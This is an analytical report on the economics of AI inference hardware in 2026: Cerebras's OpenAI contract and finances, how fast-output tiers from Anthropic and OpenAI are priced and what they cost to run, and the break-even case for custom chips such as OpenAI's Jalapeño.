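The warrants could give OpenAI as much as 12% of Cerebras. Cerebras valued them at about $82 each at the end of 2025, or $2.7 billion in total. This amounts to a discount of roughly 10% on the contract, at the expense of Cerebras's other shareholders. Accounting rules require Cerebras to subtract the warrants' value from its revenue over the life of the contract.

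Under the contract, OpenAI bears the risk that its users' demand for fast output will be lower than it expects, because it has agreed to buy the first 750 megawatts either way. It also reimburses Cerebras for rent, electricity and security at the data centres. Cerebras bears most of the other risks. According to *Risk Factors*, the chapter of its stock-market filing on risks to investors, OpenAI may cancel some or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers capacity late or its service fails too often. Cerebras might then have to repay the loan at once, and OpenAI could take control of the loan money still in the bank.

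Cerebras also bears the risk that its machines will lose value. Xie and colleagues assume that such systems last for more than five years, but OpenAI may leave after three or four. Cerebras would then own thousands of wafers with 44 GB of memory each and have to find other users for them, by which time models may have grown again. OpenAI benefits from any success through its shares, but doesn't have to keep the hardware if the bet fails.

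Even one of the world's largest users of inference has therefore chosen to rent the hardware. A company with less to spend would be unlikely to get similar terms, but it can avoid most of the same risk by paying for tokens as it uses them.

The contract also limits adoption of the hardware. According to *Risk Factors*, it prevents Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some unnamed competitors of OpenAI.

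### Flotation and results

Cerebras raised $5.55 billion before fees in its May 2026 flotation, selling 30 million shares at $185 each. The total reached $6.4 billion with the additional shares that the banks had a right to buy, and Cerebras (2026) calls the flotation the largest ever by a chip company. The share price peaked at $386.34 on 14 May. By the end of November it was about 46% below the flotation price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026).

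Cerebras's revenue has grown quickly from a low base. It rose from $290 million in 2024 to $510 million in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was $211 million, 55% more than a year earlier. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that the company's preferred adjusted figure, which excludes the warrants and the costs that customers reimburse, was $231 million, up 70%. Cerebras still made a loss, but its adjusted operating margin of −14% was better than the −24% it had forecast three months earlier.

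The sources of revenue changed even more than the total. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) gives the figures below, from which each part's share can be calculated.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and other services | about $39 million (29%) | $142 million (67%) |
| Hardware | $97 million (71%) | $69 million (33%) |

The accounting for warrants probably explains part of the fall in hardware sales, since Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reports adjusted hardware revenue of $86 million. With or without the adjustment, a quarter's hardware sales would pay for only two or three installations of 40 systems, at about $30 million per installation, so few companies can be buying wafers to run the largest models themselves.

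Cerebras's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of hardware and services, was 45% in the first quarter. Yicai reports that it fell to 20% in the third, when analysts had expected 35.7%. In August, Cerebras (2026) forecast 38% to 40% on its adjusted measure, so the 20% probably follows standard accounting. If so, the $36 million that Cerebras subtracted for warrants explains much of the gap, and without it the margin would have been about 32%. Share awards to staff, which Cerebras began to count as a cost after the flotation, probably explain some of the rest.

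Cerebras expects adjusted revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, and its managers have repeatedly predicted that revenue will triple in 2027.

### Customers beyond OpenAI

Until recently Cerebras sold most of its machines to two related customers in the United Arab Emirates. The technology group G42 accounted for 85% of its revenue in 2024. In 2025 G42 accounted for 24% and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence for 62%. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI's share was 34%, or about $72 million, according to Prior. Cerebras now depends less on any one customer for its current revenue, but most of the growth it has promised investors still depends on OpenAI.

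Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed in March to become the first large cloud company to install Cerebras's machines in its own data centres. The preliminary agreement includes a lease for several years and warrants for 2.7 million Cerebras shares. The warrants depend on AWS making purchases far beyond the first lease and on certain other conditions. AWS has to pay $100 for each share, while OpenAI pays almost nothing for its shares.

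Deals with Oracle and Microsoft followed in the autumn. Cerebras announced the Microsoft agreement with its third-quarter results on 12 November but gave few details, and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, expects the first revenue from it in early 2027. Wheatley notes that the company's undelivered orders rose only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of September, which did little to ease worries that the new deals are small. However, the September figure does not include the Microsoft deal, which Feldman said the companies had signed about a month before the announcement, after the quarter had ended.

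Cerebras also has more ordinary companies as customers. In August it named the payments company Block, the design software firm Figma, the research service AlphaSense, the drug maker GSK and CrowdStrike, a security company that uses fast models to check its customers' network traffic. Cerebras describes them as users of fast inference, which a company can use without owning a machine. According to the prospectus, Cerebras installs hardware on site for customers concerned about data security or national control of their data, and reaches others through its own cloud and soon through AWS. Many of the cloud customers are start-ups, and *Risk Factors* warns that some of them may fail.

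### Data centres and dependence on OpenAI

To rent out its machines, Cerebras needs buildings with enough power and cooling, and these are scarce. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, reports that its shares fell 10% in June, even though revenue had nearly doubled, because a shortage of data-centre space was reducing its margins. By August it had contracts for 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity, less than the 750 megawatts it owes OpenAI, and it also needs space for its other customers. A delay gives OpenAI the right to cancel.

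The buildings are a risk as well as a bottleneck. According to *Risk Factors*, Cerebras signs long leases that it can rarely end early, while its cloud customers mostly pay by use or sign for shorter periods. If demand falls, Cerebras still has to pay the rent. If it only sold hardware, its buyers would bear this risk.

The partnership with Nvidia raised Cerebras's share price by about 26% on 1 December. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter revenue target, and the next day Cerebras's shares fell almost 18%, to $105.36. Prior estimates OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as in September. OpenAI has not said that it will reduce its order, but if it could not pay, Cerebras would have to find other customers for wafers it had already built and data centres it had already leased.

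## 2026: what customers pay for faster answers

OpenAI's order for Cerebras's wafers makes sense only if OpenAI's customers pay extra for fast output. The extra they need to pay depends on how many fewer tokens a machine produces in total when its operator sets it to answer quickly.

### What speed costs the provider

An inference system costs about the same per hour however its operator uses it, because most of the money goes on the hardware, the power and the building. The cost of a token is therefore:

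cost per token = cost of the system per hour ÷ tokens it produces in an hour

Suppose a system costs $300 an hour. With 100 users at 50 tokens a second each, it produces 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $17. With 10 users at 200 tokens a second each, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million cost about $42. Giving each user answers four times as fast makes each token cost 2.5 times as much.

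These figures assume that the system is always full. A company that bought it for its own staff and used it for 40 hours a week would still pay for all 168 hours in the week. Its cost per token would be 4.2 times as high, or about $70 and $175 per million. A provider with customers in many time zones can avoid much of this waste.

A provider whose machines are full has to give up standard customers to serve fast ones, so it should compare what each setting earns in an hour, which is the price per token times the tokens produced. The fast setting earns more if:

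fast price ÷ standard price > standard throughput ÷ fast throughput

In the example, the right-hand side is 5,000 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5. If the provider charges six times the standard price for fast tokens, the machine earns 2.4 times as much per hour as before. At twice the standard price, it earns 20% less. Speed does not appear in the condition and matters only because it affects what customers will pay.

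The test is easier for a provider with idle machines, because its fast price only has to cover the cost of the fast tokens. If the standard price is $50 per million tokens, a fast price of $60 would cover the $42 cost. The machine would earn $432 an hour, which is less than half of the $900 it could earn from a full load of standard customers but more than it would earn idle.

The loss of throughput on real GPUs can be much larger than in this example. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 at half a byte per weight for *InferenceX v2*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark. A million output tokens cost about $0.56 at 50 tokens a second per user, and around $4 at 125 tokens a second. The GPUs cost the same per hour in both cases, so their total throughput must have fallen about sevenfold. Because each user also received tokens 2.5 times as fast, the number of users served at once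 must have fallen almost eighteenfold.

### Prices since February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that it said was 2.5 times as fast, at six times the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that a million output tokens cost $150 instead of the usual $25, and a million input tokens $30 instead of $5. Some users guessed that this needed new hardware, but Patel and colleagues pointed out that their B200 results showed nearly the same trade-off on ordinary GPUs.

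Fast mode for Opus 4.6 became slower after launch, but its price stayed the same. Xie and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, and found that fast mode at first exceeded 100 tokens a second. By May it had dropped to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed of about 40. A slower fast mode lets a provider put more users on each machine, so the mode may have become more profitable as it slowed. Xie and colleagues believed it was already Anthropic's highest-margin product.

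Anthropic then cut the premium, pricing fast mode for Opus 4.8 at $50 per million output tokens, a third of the earlier price and twice the standard one, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. The cost-management firm Finout (2026) reported the same prices for Opus 5, which came out on 24 July. Anthropic's user guide, *Fast mode*, now lists $40 for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model. It still advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

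OpenAI offers two speeds above its standard one. On 30 July it renamed an older priority service Fast mode, which it advertises as up to 2.5 times the standard speed (*Fast mode*). OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on 13 August, announced a tier for the GPT-5.6 Sol model with speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, or 14 times the standard. OpenAI opened the preview to selected customers and gave no price.

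Advertised speeds are maximums, and guarantees are lower. If 750 tokens a second is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second, and 2.5 times that is about 134. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promised large customers only that GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed 80 tokens a second in Fast mode, about 1.5 times the standard speed. It gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode.

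OpenAI now charges more the faster a customer wants an answer. The table shows what a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost, according to OpenAI's current price list, *Flagship models*.

| Service | Price | Multiple of the standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for large jobs that can wait | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background, finished within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background, finished within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
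| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

The premium applies to input tokens too, even though the customer mainly wants the output sooner. Coding agents send their whole history with each request, and the median request that Xie and colleagues collected had about 96,000 input tokens. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra has all of that text cached and writes 500 tokens in reply. At standard prices, the cached input costs about 3.8 cents and the output 2 cents. Fast mode doubles both, so about two-thirds of the extra cost is for text the model has already processed.

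Switching can cost more than that. Anthropic keeps separate caches for its fast and standard modes, so a user who turns on fast mode in the middle of a conversation pays the full input price for everything so far. For a 96,000-token conversation with Opus 5, that is about $0.96 before fast mode produces any output.

### Which hardware runs the fast tiers

OpenAI ran its August preview on Cerebras's wafers. Seven weeks later it offered Ultrafast for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, at up to eight times the standard speed. It charges $300 per million output tokens, six times the standard price. The account in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that GPUs can be fast, but OpenAI's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, supports it. He says in the article that Astra can write efficient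 low-level programs for the GPUs, which would help with the start-up and synchronisation delays that Shan and colleagues found.

Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model in a different configuration and does not name the hardware it runs on. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic runs its coding agent on Trainium, an Amazon chip that relies on HBM. The table compares the fast tiers.

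| Service | Speed, as a multiple of standard | Price, as a multiple of standard | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 fast mode | 2.5 at launch, 1.75 by May | 6 | Undisclosed |
| Opus 5 fast mode | Up to 2.5 | 2 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | Up to 2.5 | 2 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview | Up to 14 | Not announced | Cerebras |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 8 | 6 | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs |

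On the B200s that Patel and colleagues tested, fast tokens cost seven times as much to produce as standard ones. A provider that charged twice its standard price for 2.5 times the speed would therefore profit on fast tokens only if its standard price were more than 3.5 times what a standard token costs it. Anthropic and OpenAI may have margins that high on some models, but they may also have made fast output cheaper to produce.

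Speculative decoding can make fast answers cheaper without new chips. Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's GB300 racks at 150 tokens a second per user, with and without multi-token prediction, a version of the technique in which extra parts of the large model guess the upcoming tokens. Multi-token prediction cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11. If each step produces two tokens, a user who wants 150 tokens a second needs only 75 steps a second, and at that pace a GPU can serve far more users at once. The gain is smaller at ordinary speeds, where large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy, so the technique narrows the cost gap between a fast tier and a standard one.

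In 2025, Epoch AI published Erdil's analysis of inference economics, which modelled how the cost of a token rises with speed, mainly on H100s. At the fastest setting for Llama 3 70B, 26 H100s at $2 an hour each cost $52 an hour and give a single user 234 tokens a second, or about 840,000 an hour. A million tokens then cost about $62. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produce 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116. Some of the gain comes from storing each weight in half a byte instead of one. Faster tokens still cost more, but GPUs have since improved most at high speeds, where SRAM-based chips have their advantage.

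Customers have also come to see higher prices as normal. In 2025 a provider would have struggled to sell output from a model the size of Llama 3 70B at $62 per million tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI now charge $80 to $300 for fast output from their strongest models, though these are much more capable than Llama 3 70B.

### Small premiums on open models

Speed costs little extra when several firms sell the same model. An unsigned analysis, Deadline / Dividend's *The Deadline Dividend* (2026), collected figures that Artificial Analysis published on 13 August for GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model. Cerebras delivered 1,790 tokens a second, compared with 701 from SambaNova, 476 from Groq and a median of 171 across 16 services. Cerebras charged $0.75 per million output tokens, only 25% more than the median, for more than ten times the speed. (Its service also scored lower than SambaNova's on an accuracy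 check, 87% against 98%, so part of the low price may reflect lower quality.)

Prices and speeds for DeepSeek R1 follow a similar pattern on the services that Patel and colleagues compared in February. Crusoe, a cloud company, delivered 36 tokens a second and charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. Nebius delivered 167 tokens a second and charged $2 for input and $6 for output, although it used a more compressed version of the model. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe's output cost it at most $2.96 per million tokens, a gross margin of up to 45%, before any loss from idle machines.

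Anthropic and OpenAI can charge multiples of their standard prices for faster answers because nobody else sets the price of their models. A company that buys fast chips to sell open models competes with every other firm that runs the same weights. In these two comparisons, the fast service charged at most 25% more for output, though Nebius charged about 50% more than Crusoe for input. This affects how far the hardware will spread, because most companies that might buy it to sell tokens could only offer open models. Much of the money customers pay for speed seems to go to the model's owner.

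### The prices that Nvidia assumes

Nvidia's case for adding Groq's chips to its GPU racks depends on steep premiums. Nvidia's product page assumes five price levels per million tokens:

- Free, for a model with 235 billion weights and 32,000 tokens of cached text
- $3, for a model with a trillion weights and 128,000 tokens
- $6, for a model with 2 trillion weights and 128,000 tokens
- $45, for the same 2-trillion-weight model with 400,000 tokens, at high speed
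- $150, for the same model and text length, at a higher speed still

Nvidia's claim of ten times the revenue rests on these estimates. Customers do pay as much as $150 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges $300 for GPT-6 Astra in Ultrafast, but that is only six times the model's standard price of $50. Nvidia assumes that the price can rise from $6 to $45, or 7.5 times, for more speed and longer text, and then to $150, or 25 times the $6 price. Six is the largest multiple that OpenAI or Anthropic has charged, and Anthropic cut its own to two within months. If customers compare the price of a fast tier with the standard price, Nvidia's top prices are far too high. Nvidia could still be right about a few customers for whom a fast answer is worth much more than a slow one, such as a bank checking a payment before it goes through.

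### Evidence of demand

According to Xie and colleagues, 80% of SemiAnalysis's AI spending in April 2026 went to Opus 4.6 in fast mode, when the firm's total spending peaked at a rate of $10 million a year. Many of its engineers then refused to move to Opus 4.7 because it lacked a fast mode. This evidence comes from actual spending rather than a survey, and it shows that some professional users will give up quality for speed.

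It says little about other companies. SemiAnalysis employs engineers who spend their days with coding agents, writes about chips for a living, and pays the bill for its staff. A share of spending also makes the mode look more popular than it was. If the firm spent the rest of its money on Opus 4.6 at the standard price, then fast mode accounted for:

0.4 × 6 ÷ (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1) = 80% of spending

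About 40% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the bill. If some of the other 20% was spent on cheaper models, that share of tokens was below 40%.

The prices explain why such a firm would pay. For an agent writing 50,000 tokens while a developer waits, Opus 4.6 in fast mode cost $6.25 more than in standard mode and saved 12.5 minutes, at 100 tokens a second instead of 40. The developer's employer therefore paid about $30 per hour saved. At the 70 tokens a second that Xie and colleagues later observed, it paid about $42. With Opus 5, whose fast mode is twice the standard price, the cost would be about $6 per hour saved if the speeds were the same. The premium on input tokens raises all three figures, but $6 an hour is far below what a software developer costs in most rich countries.

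The developer saves this time only if they are waiting for the answer. Someone who starts several agents and reads their results later gains very little from faster agents. Anthropic itself recommends standard mode for long tasks that run without supervision. Stratechery expects such work to become by far the largest market for inference, and fast answers for people to be a relatively small one. OpenAI targets the same customers with discounts of 30% to 50% for work that can wait.

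Slow answers can also leave equipment idle, which may cost more than keeping people waiting. Patel and colleagues describe an agent that runs experiments on a $3.3 million rack of GPUs. If the model takes 2.5 times as long to decide what to do next, the company needs 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work in the same time, which costs nearly $5 million more. This is an upper bound, because it assumes the racks are idle for nearly all the time the model spends deciding. Few companies run agents on equipment this expensive.

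Vendors measure the time that their services save, which is not the same as productivity. Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on six office tasks, and according to Deadline / Dividend the model finished in 83 seconds on Ultrafast and 464 seconds on the standard service, which is 5.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, writing tokens 14 times as fast would produce that overall speedup if it took up about 88% of the original time. The test had only six tasks, and Cerebras chose them.

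Faster chips also expose other delays. When OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras's wafers, the time its own servers took to handle each request became noticeable. OpenAI cut that overhead by caching more and keeping connections open, and reports that this made agents' work up to 40% faster.

Speed may be worth most when it lets a task finish before a deadline. Deadline / Dividend describes an agent that takes eight steps, each with 1,000 tokens of output and 2.25 seconds of other delays. To finish in 30 seconds, the model must write at least 667 tokens a second. At that speed, a shop or a bank can use the agent while a customer is still there, instead of running it in the background. The uses that OpenAI suggests for Ultrafast include two where a fast answer matters in this way, resolving checkout problems and finding the cause of a system failure. The trading firm Jane Street, one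 of the first customers, said the speed let developers work alongside the model in a more focused way. OpenAI chose both the customers and the quotations, so they are evidence that such uses exist, but not of how common they are.

The share of tokens that customers buy at fast prices would be better evidence than any of these examples, but Anthropic and OpenAI give only prices and speeds in their guides to these services, not usage. Fast mode does not seem to be the normal way to use Anthropic's models. Anthropic turns it off by default for organisations until an administrator enables it, and no subscription includes it, so subscribers must buy extra credits to use it.

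Anthropic's premium fell from six times the standard price to two, perhaps because fast output has become cheaper to produce or because too few customers would pay the old price. OpenAI is due to double the price of GPT-6.2 in Ultrafast on 1 March 2027, from three times the standard price to six, which will help to show which explanation is right. If it keeps to that date, it presumably expects enough customers to stay.

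## June to September 2026: AI companies design their own chips, and what that costs

OpenAI rents computing capacity from Cerebras and runs many of its models on Nvidia's GPUs, but in June 2026 it also unveiled Jalapeño, its own inference chip (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was setting up a team to design chips for its Claude models. Jonathan Ross had predicted in 2025 that both companies would have to design their own chips. Designing a chip costs far more up front than buying or renting one, and a company can estimate whether it is large enough to try.

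### How many chips repay a design

A company pays the design cost once, whether it goes on to install ten chips or a million. It earns the money back gradually, because each in-house chip should cost less to own than the merchant chip it replaces. The design pays for itself if:

saving per chip × number of chips deployed before the design is outdated > design cost

Several industry estimates put the design cost of an advanced AI chip at about $500 million. If each chip saves $10,000, the company needs:

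$500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 chips

Deloitte's price range for an eight-GPU server works out to about $50,000 per GPU, so 50,000 GPUs would cost about $2.5 billion. They would fill almost 700 racks of 72 GPUs each. If each rack served the 2,000 simultaneous users that Reiner Pope considers economical, all the racks together would serve about 1.4 million.

The table shows the break-even number for other design costs and savings.

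| Saving per chip | Design cost $250 million | Design cost $500 million | Design cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 400,000 chips |
| $5,000 | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| $10,000 | 25,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| $20,000 | 12,500 chips | 25,000 chips | 50,000 chips |

The saving is harder to estimate than the design cost, because companies rarely publish what they pay for chips. The estimate also has to compare the cost of doing the same amount of work. Suppose a GPU costs $50,000 with its share of the server and an in-house chip costs $40,000. If the two do the same work, the company saves $10,000 on each chip. If the in-house chip does only 80% as much, the company needs five of them to replace four GPUs and pays $200,000 either way.

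The saving per chip also shrinks as merchant chips improve. If a company installs 25,000 chips a year and saves $10,000 on each in the first year but $5,000 in the second, it has recovered $375 million after two years, $125 million less than the $500 million design cost.

Finally, a design can fail. If only one project in two produces a chip worth installing, the successful one has to cover the cost of both, and the break-even number doubles to 100,000.

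### What earlier research found

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) compares two buyers with the same budget. One buys a specialised processor and keeps it, while the other buys a series of ordinary processors, each better than the last. The specialised processor is the better choice if it does more work over the whole period than the ordinary ones combined.

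Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised processors a designer would have to make to recover the extra cost. The number depends on how fast ordinary processors improve. If they improve by 48% a year, a buyer who always has the newest one can do 1.9 times as much work over three years as a buyer who keeps the first one, so a specialised chip must start out at least 1.9 times as fast. If they improve by 8% a year, it needs to be only 1.1 times as fast. Thompson and Spanuth used the 48% rate for the best years of Moore's law, the long period when chips improved fastest, and the 8% rate for 2008 to 2013.

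| Advantage of the specialised processor | Ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Ordinary processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | about 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Thompson and Spanuth treated the CPU as the ordinary processor and the GPU as the most common specialised one. In language-model inference the GPU is now the ordinary processor, and it is improving much faster than 8% a year. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the output per megawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack at 5.4 times that of the older GB200 rack. By Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning, a chip only twice as good as today's GPU would need a very large market. They also used a fixed cost of about $80 million for a chip made with leading technology in 2018, which is lower than today's estimates.

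Thompson and Spanuth expected three groups to be left without specialised processors: users whose calculations gain little from them, users with too little demand, and small users who together have enough demand but cannot organise to pay for a design. Cloud companies could help the last group by paying for the design and renting out the chips. The theory therefore predicts a few designers with many customers. Thompson and Spanuth pointed out that Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were among the first to invest.

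Rewriting software adds to the cost. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019), Thompson and Spanuth estimated that rewriting costs $11 per line of code, and noted that a company that has rewritten its software is less likely to go back to general-purpose chips.

In *ASIC Clouds*, Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016) modelled data centres full of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that each do one job. Under their proposed "two-for-two rule", a company is likely to save money with its own chip if a year of the computation on existing machines costs more than twice as much as designing the chip, and if the chip at least halves the cost of each unit of work.

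The rule follows from simple arithmetic. If the new chip makes the work k times cheaper, the company saves a share of 1 − 1/k of its yearly bill, and the saving exceeds the design cost if:

yearly bill ÷ design cost > k ÷ (k − 1)

With k = 2 the right-hand side is 2, which gives the rule. A company whose bill is three times the design cost needs chips that make the work 1.5 times cheaper. At ten times the design cost, the work needs to be only 1.11 times cheaper, but at 1.1 times the design cost it needs to be 11 times cheaper. The formula agrees with the first example, where chips that cost $40,000 instead of $50,000 make the work 1.25 times cheaper. The bill must then be five times the design cost, or $2.5 billion, which is the price of 50,000 GPUs.

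In one of their simulations, for a type of image-recognition neural network, the specialised chip cost 199 times less per operation than an Nvidia GPU of the time. With an advantage that large, almost any company whose computing bill exceeds the cost of designing a chip should build one. Designers now report advantages closer to twofold over Nvidia's chips at normal speeds.

Magaki and colleagues also described how many small firms designed their own chips for Bitcoin mining, the computation that adds transactions to the currency's ledger. Firms designed more than 27 different mining chips in about three years. One early firm raised the money by selling shares, and others took orders in advance. The first chips used old, cheap manufacturing processes. Mining repeats the same calculation billions of times, and that calculation never changed, so designers didn't have to guess what a chip would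 need to run in two years' time.

Most of those firms then stopped selling machines and ran the chips in their own data centres. They could start earning as soon as the chips arrived, and did not have to adapt them to customers' buildings or help with installation. Groq did the same in 2024.

### What the design cost consists of

Most of the cost of designing a chip is for engineers, licences, software and masks. The engineers decide how the chip should work, describe its logic in code, test it in simulation and turn it into a physical layout. The company usually licenses some blocks, such as the circuits that connect to memory, and pays for design software. The foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies have designed, then needs a set of masks, one for each layer of the chip.

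*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists mask prices for eight generations of manufacturing. A set cost about $65,000 at 250 nanometres, $2.25 million at 28 and $5.7 million at 16. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a full set at about $30 million at 5 nanometres. That is about five times the price at 16 nanometres, but only 6% of the cost of an AI chip that takes $500 million to design. Masks accounted for up to 90% of the design cost of some cryptocurrency mining chips, because their logic was so simple.

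A project may also need more than one set of masks. Jalapeño has a main processor die and a smaller die for outside connections, and by August the factory was already making a revised version of the chip.

The cost of engineers depends on how many the company needs and for how long. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reports that a job advertisement for the chip team offers $320,000 to $485,000 a year. A team of 300 at the middle of that range would cost about $120 million a year in salaries. Khazraee and colleagues add 65% for benefits and supplies, which brings it to about $200 million. OpenAI took about 16 months from its first hires to a finished design, according to Shan and colleagues, and over 16 months such a team would cost about $265 million. (The figure of 300 is an assumption, and a company with a design partner can manage with fewer.)

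Published cost estimates vary widely. ARY News' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, gives roughly half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. Marvell's *The Custom Era of Chips* gives more than $500 million for a platform to produce chips at 3 or 2 nanometres. TechRound cites an earlier Reuters report about OpenAI, which said that one version of a chip could cost $500 million and that software and supporting systems could double that. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* adds that established companies pay less because they already have working blocks and code. The last column of the table shows how many chips it would take to recover each estimated cost if each chip saved $10,000.

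| Source | Estimate | What it covers | Chips to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Spanuth | $80 million | Leading technology in 2018 | 8,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | $184 million | 16 chips at 5 nm, wired for a single model | 18,400 |
| ARY News | about $500 million | An advanced AI chip | 50,000 |
| Marvell | over $500 million | A platform for 3 nm or 2 nm | over 50,000 |
| Tom's Hardware | $725 million | A 2 nm chip with little reuse of earlier work | 72,500 |
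| TechRound | up to $1 billion | One version, with software and systems | 100,000 |

Three of the six estimates are close to $500 million before software, but they are less independent than they look. Two come from Reuters and the third from Marvell, which earns money by helping other companies design chips. Much of the difference among the six comes from what each one includes. At $11 per line, rewriting a million lines of code would cost only $11 million, whereas Reuters' sources thought software and systems could cost as much as the chip. An AI company starting from nothing has to write the programs that run on the chip, the tools to test them and the software that serves users.

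### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI designed Jalapeño with two partners. Broadcom turned the design into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and Celestica built the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

OpenAI says that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 months to two years as the usual time. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Sixteen months is fast for a company that started without a chip team, but not much faster than usual.

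The chip keeps model weights in HBM, as GPUs do. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 216 GB of memory, 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth and a chip power rating of 700 watts. OpenAI left out many features that GPUs need for other work and tried to remove the small delays that keep GPUs far below their theoretical speed. It divided the processor into 64 slices and gave each its own part of the memory, so most reads travel a short, predictable distance. Engineers decide in advance where to put the weights and the KV cache.

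OpenAI also rejected separated inference, at least for this chip, so every Jalapeño does both prefill and decode. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between prompts and answers changes during the day and has changed greatly over the years, so a provider with two kinds of chip will sometimes have one kind idle while requests queue for the other. A large provider with steady, predictable traffic can still gain from separating the two.

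In August, OpenAI presented its first results for Jalapeño at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers, and published them in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It compared Jalapeño with two Nvidia Blackwell systems, the GB200 and GB300, on three open models, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. OpenAI counted prompt and answer tokens together and divided the total by each chip's rated power. The per-chip figures in the table are OpenAI's results multiplied by that rated power.

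| Model | Compared with | Peak tokens per kilowatt | Peak tokens per chip | Top speed for one user (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.1 times | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 0.8 times | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 0.8 times | 694 against 182 |

On the two larger models, one Jalapeño produces fewer tokens than one GB300, because it uses half the power. To save money on equipment, OpenAI would have to pay proportionally less for each Jalapeño. If a GB300 cost $50,000, a Jalapeño running Kimi K2.5 would have to cost less than about $38,000.

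OpenAI has another reason to want the chip, though. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres, rather than money or floor space. By OpenAI's figures, a data centre using Jalapeño produces 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens from the same electricity supply, and OpenAI can sell the extra tokens. The break-even formula leaves out these extra sales, so it understates the chip's value to a company that cannot get more power.

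OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño had 54 to 104 times the throughput of the Nvidia system, measured at the highest speed the Nvidia system reached in each test, when it was serving very few users. Nvidia's claim of 35 times the throughput for its Groq racks also depends on choosing a speed at which the older system does badly.

Shan and colleagues saw the tests run in OpenAI's laboratory, and found that the answers to a set of mathematics problems were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips. They raised three objections to the comparison:

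- OpenAI supplied the numbers, and did not run the long conversations with many turns that real coding agents produce.
- The models were not the newest or largest open ones, which are harder to get working on a new chip.
- Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest kind of HBM, so its real competitor is Rubin, which Nvidia was already starting to ship.

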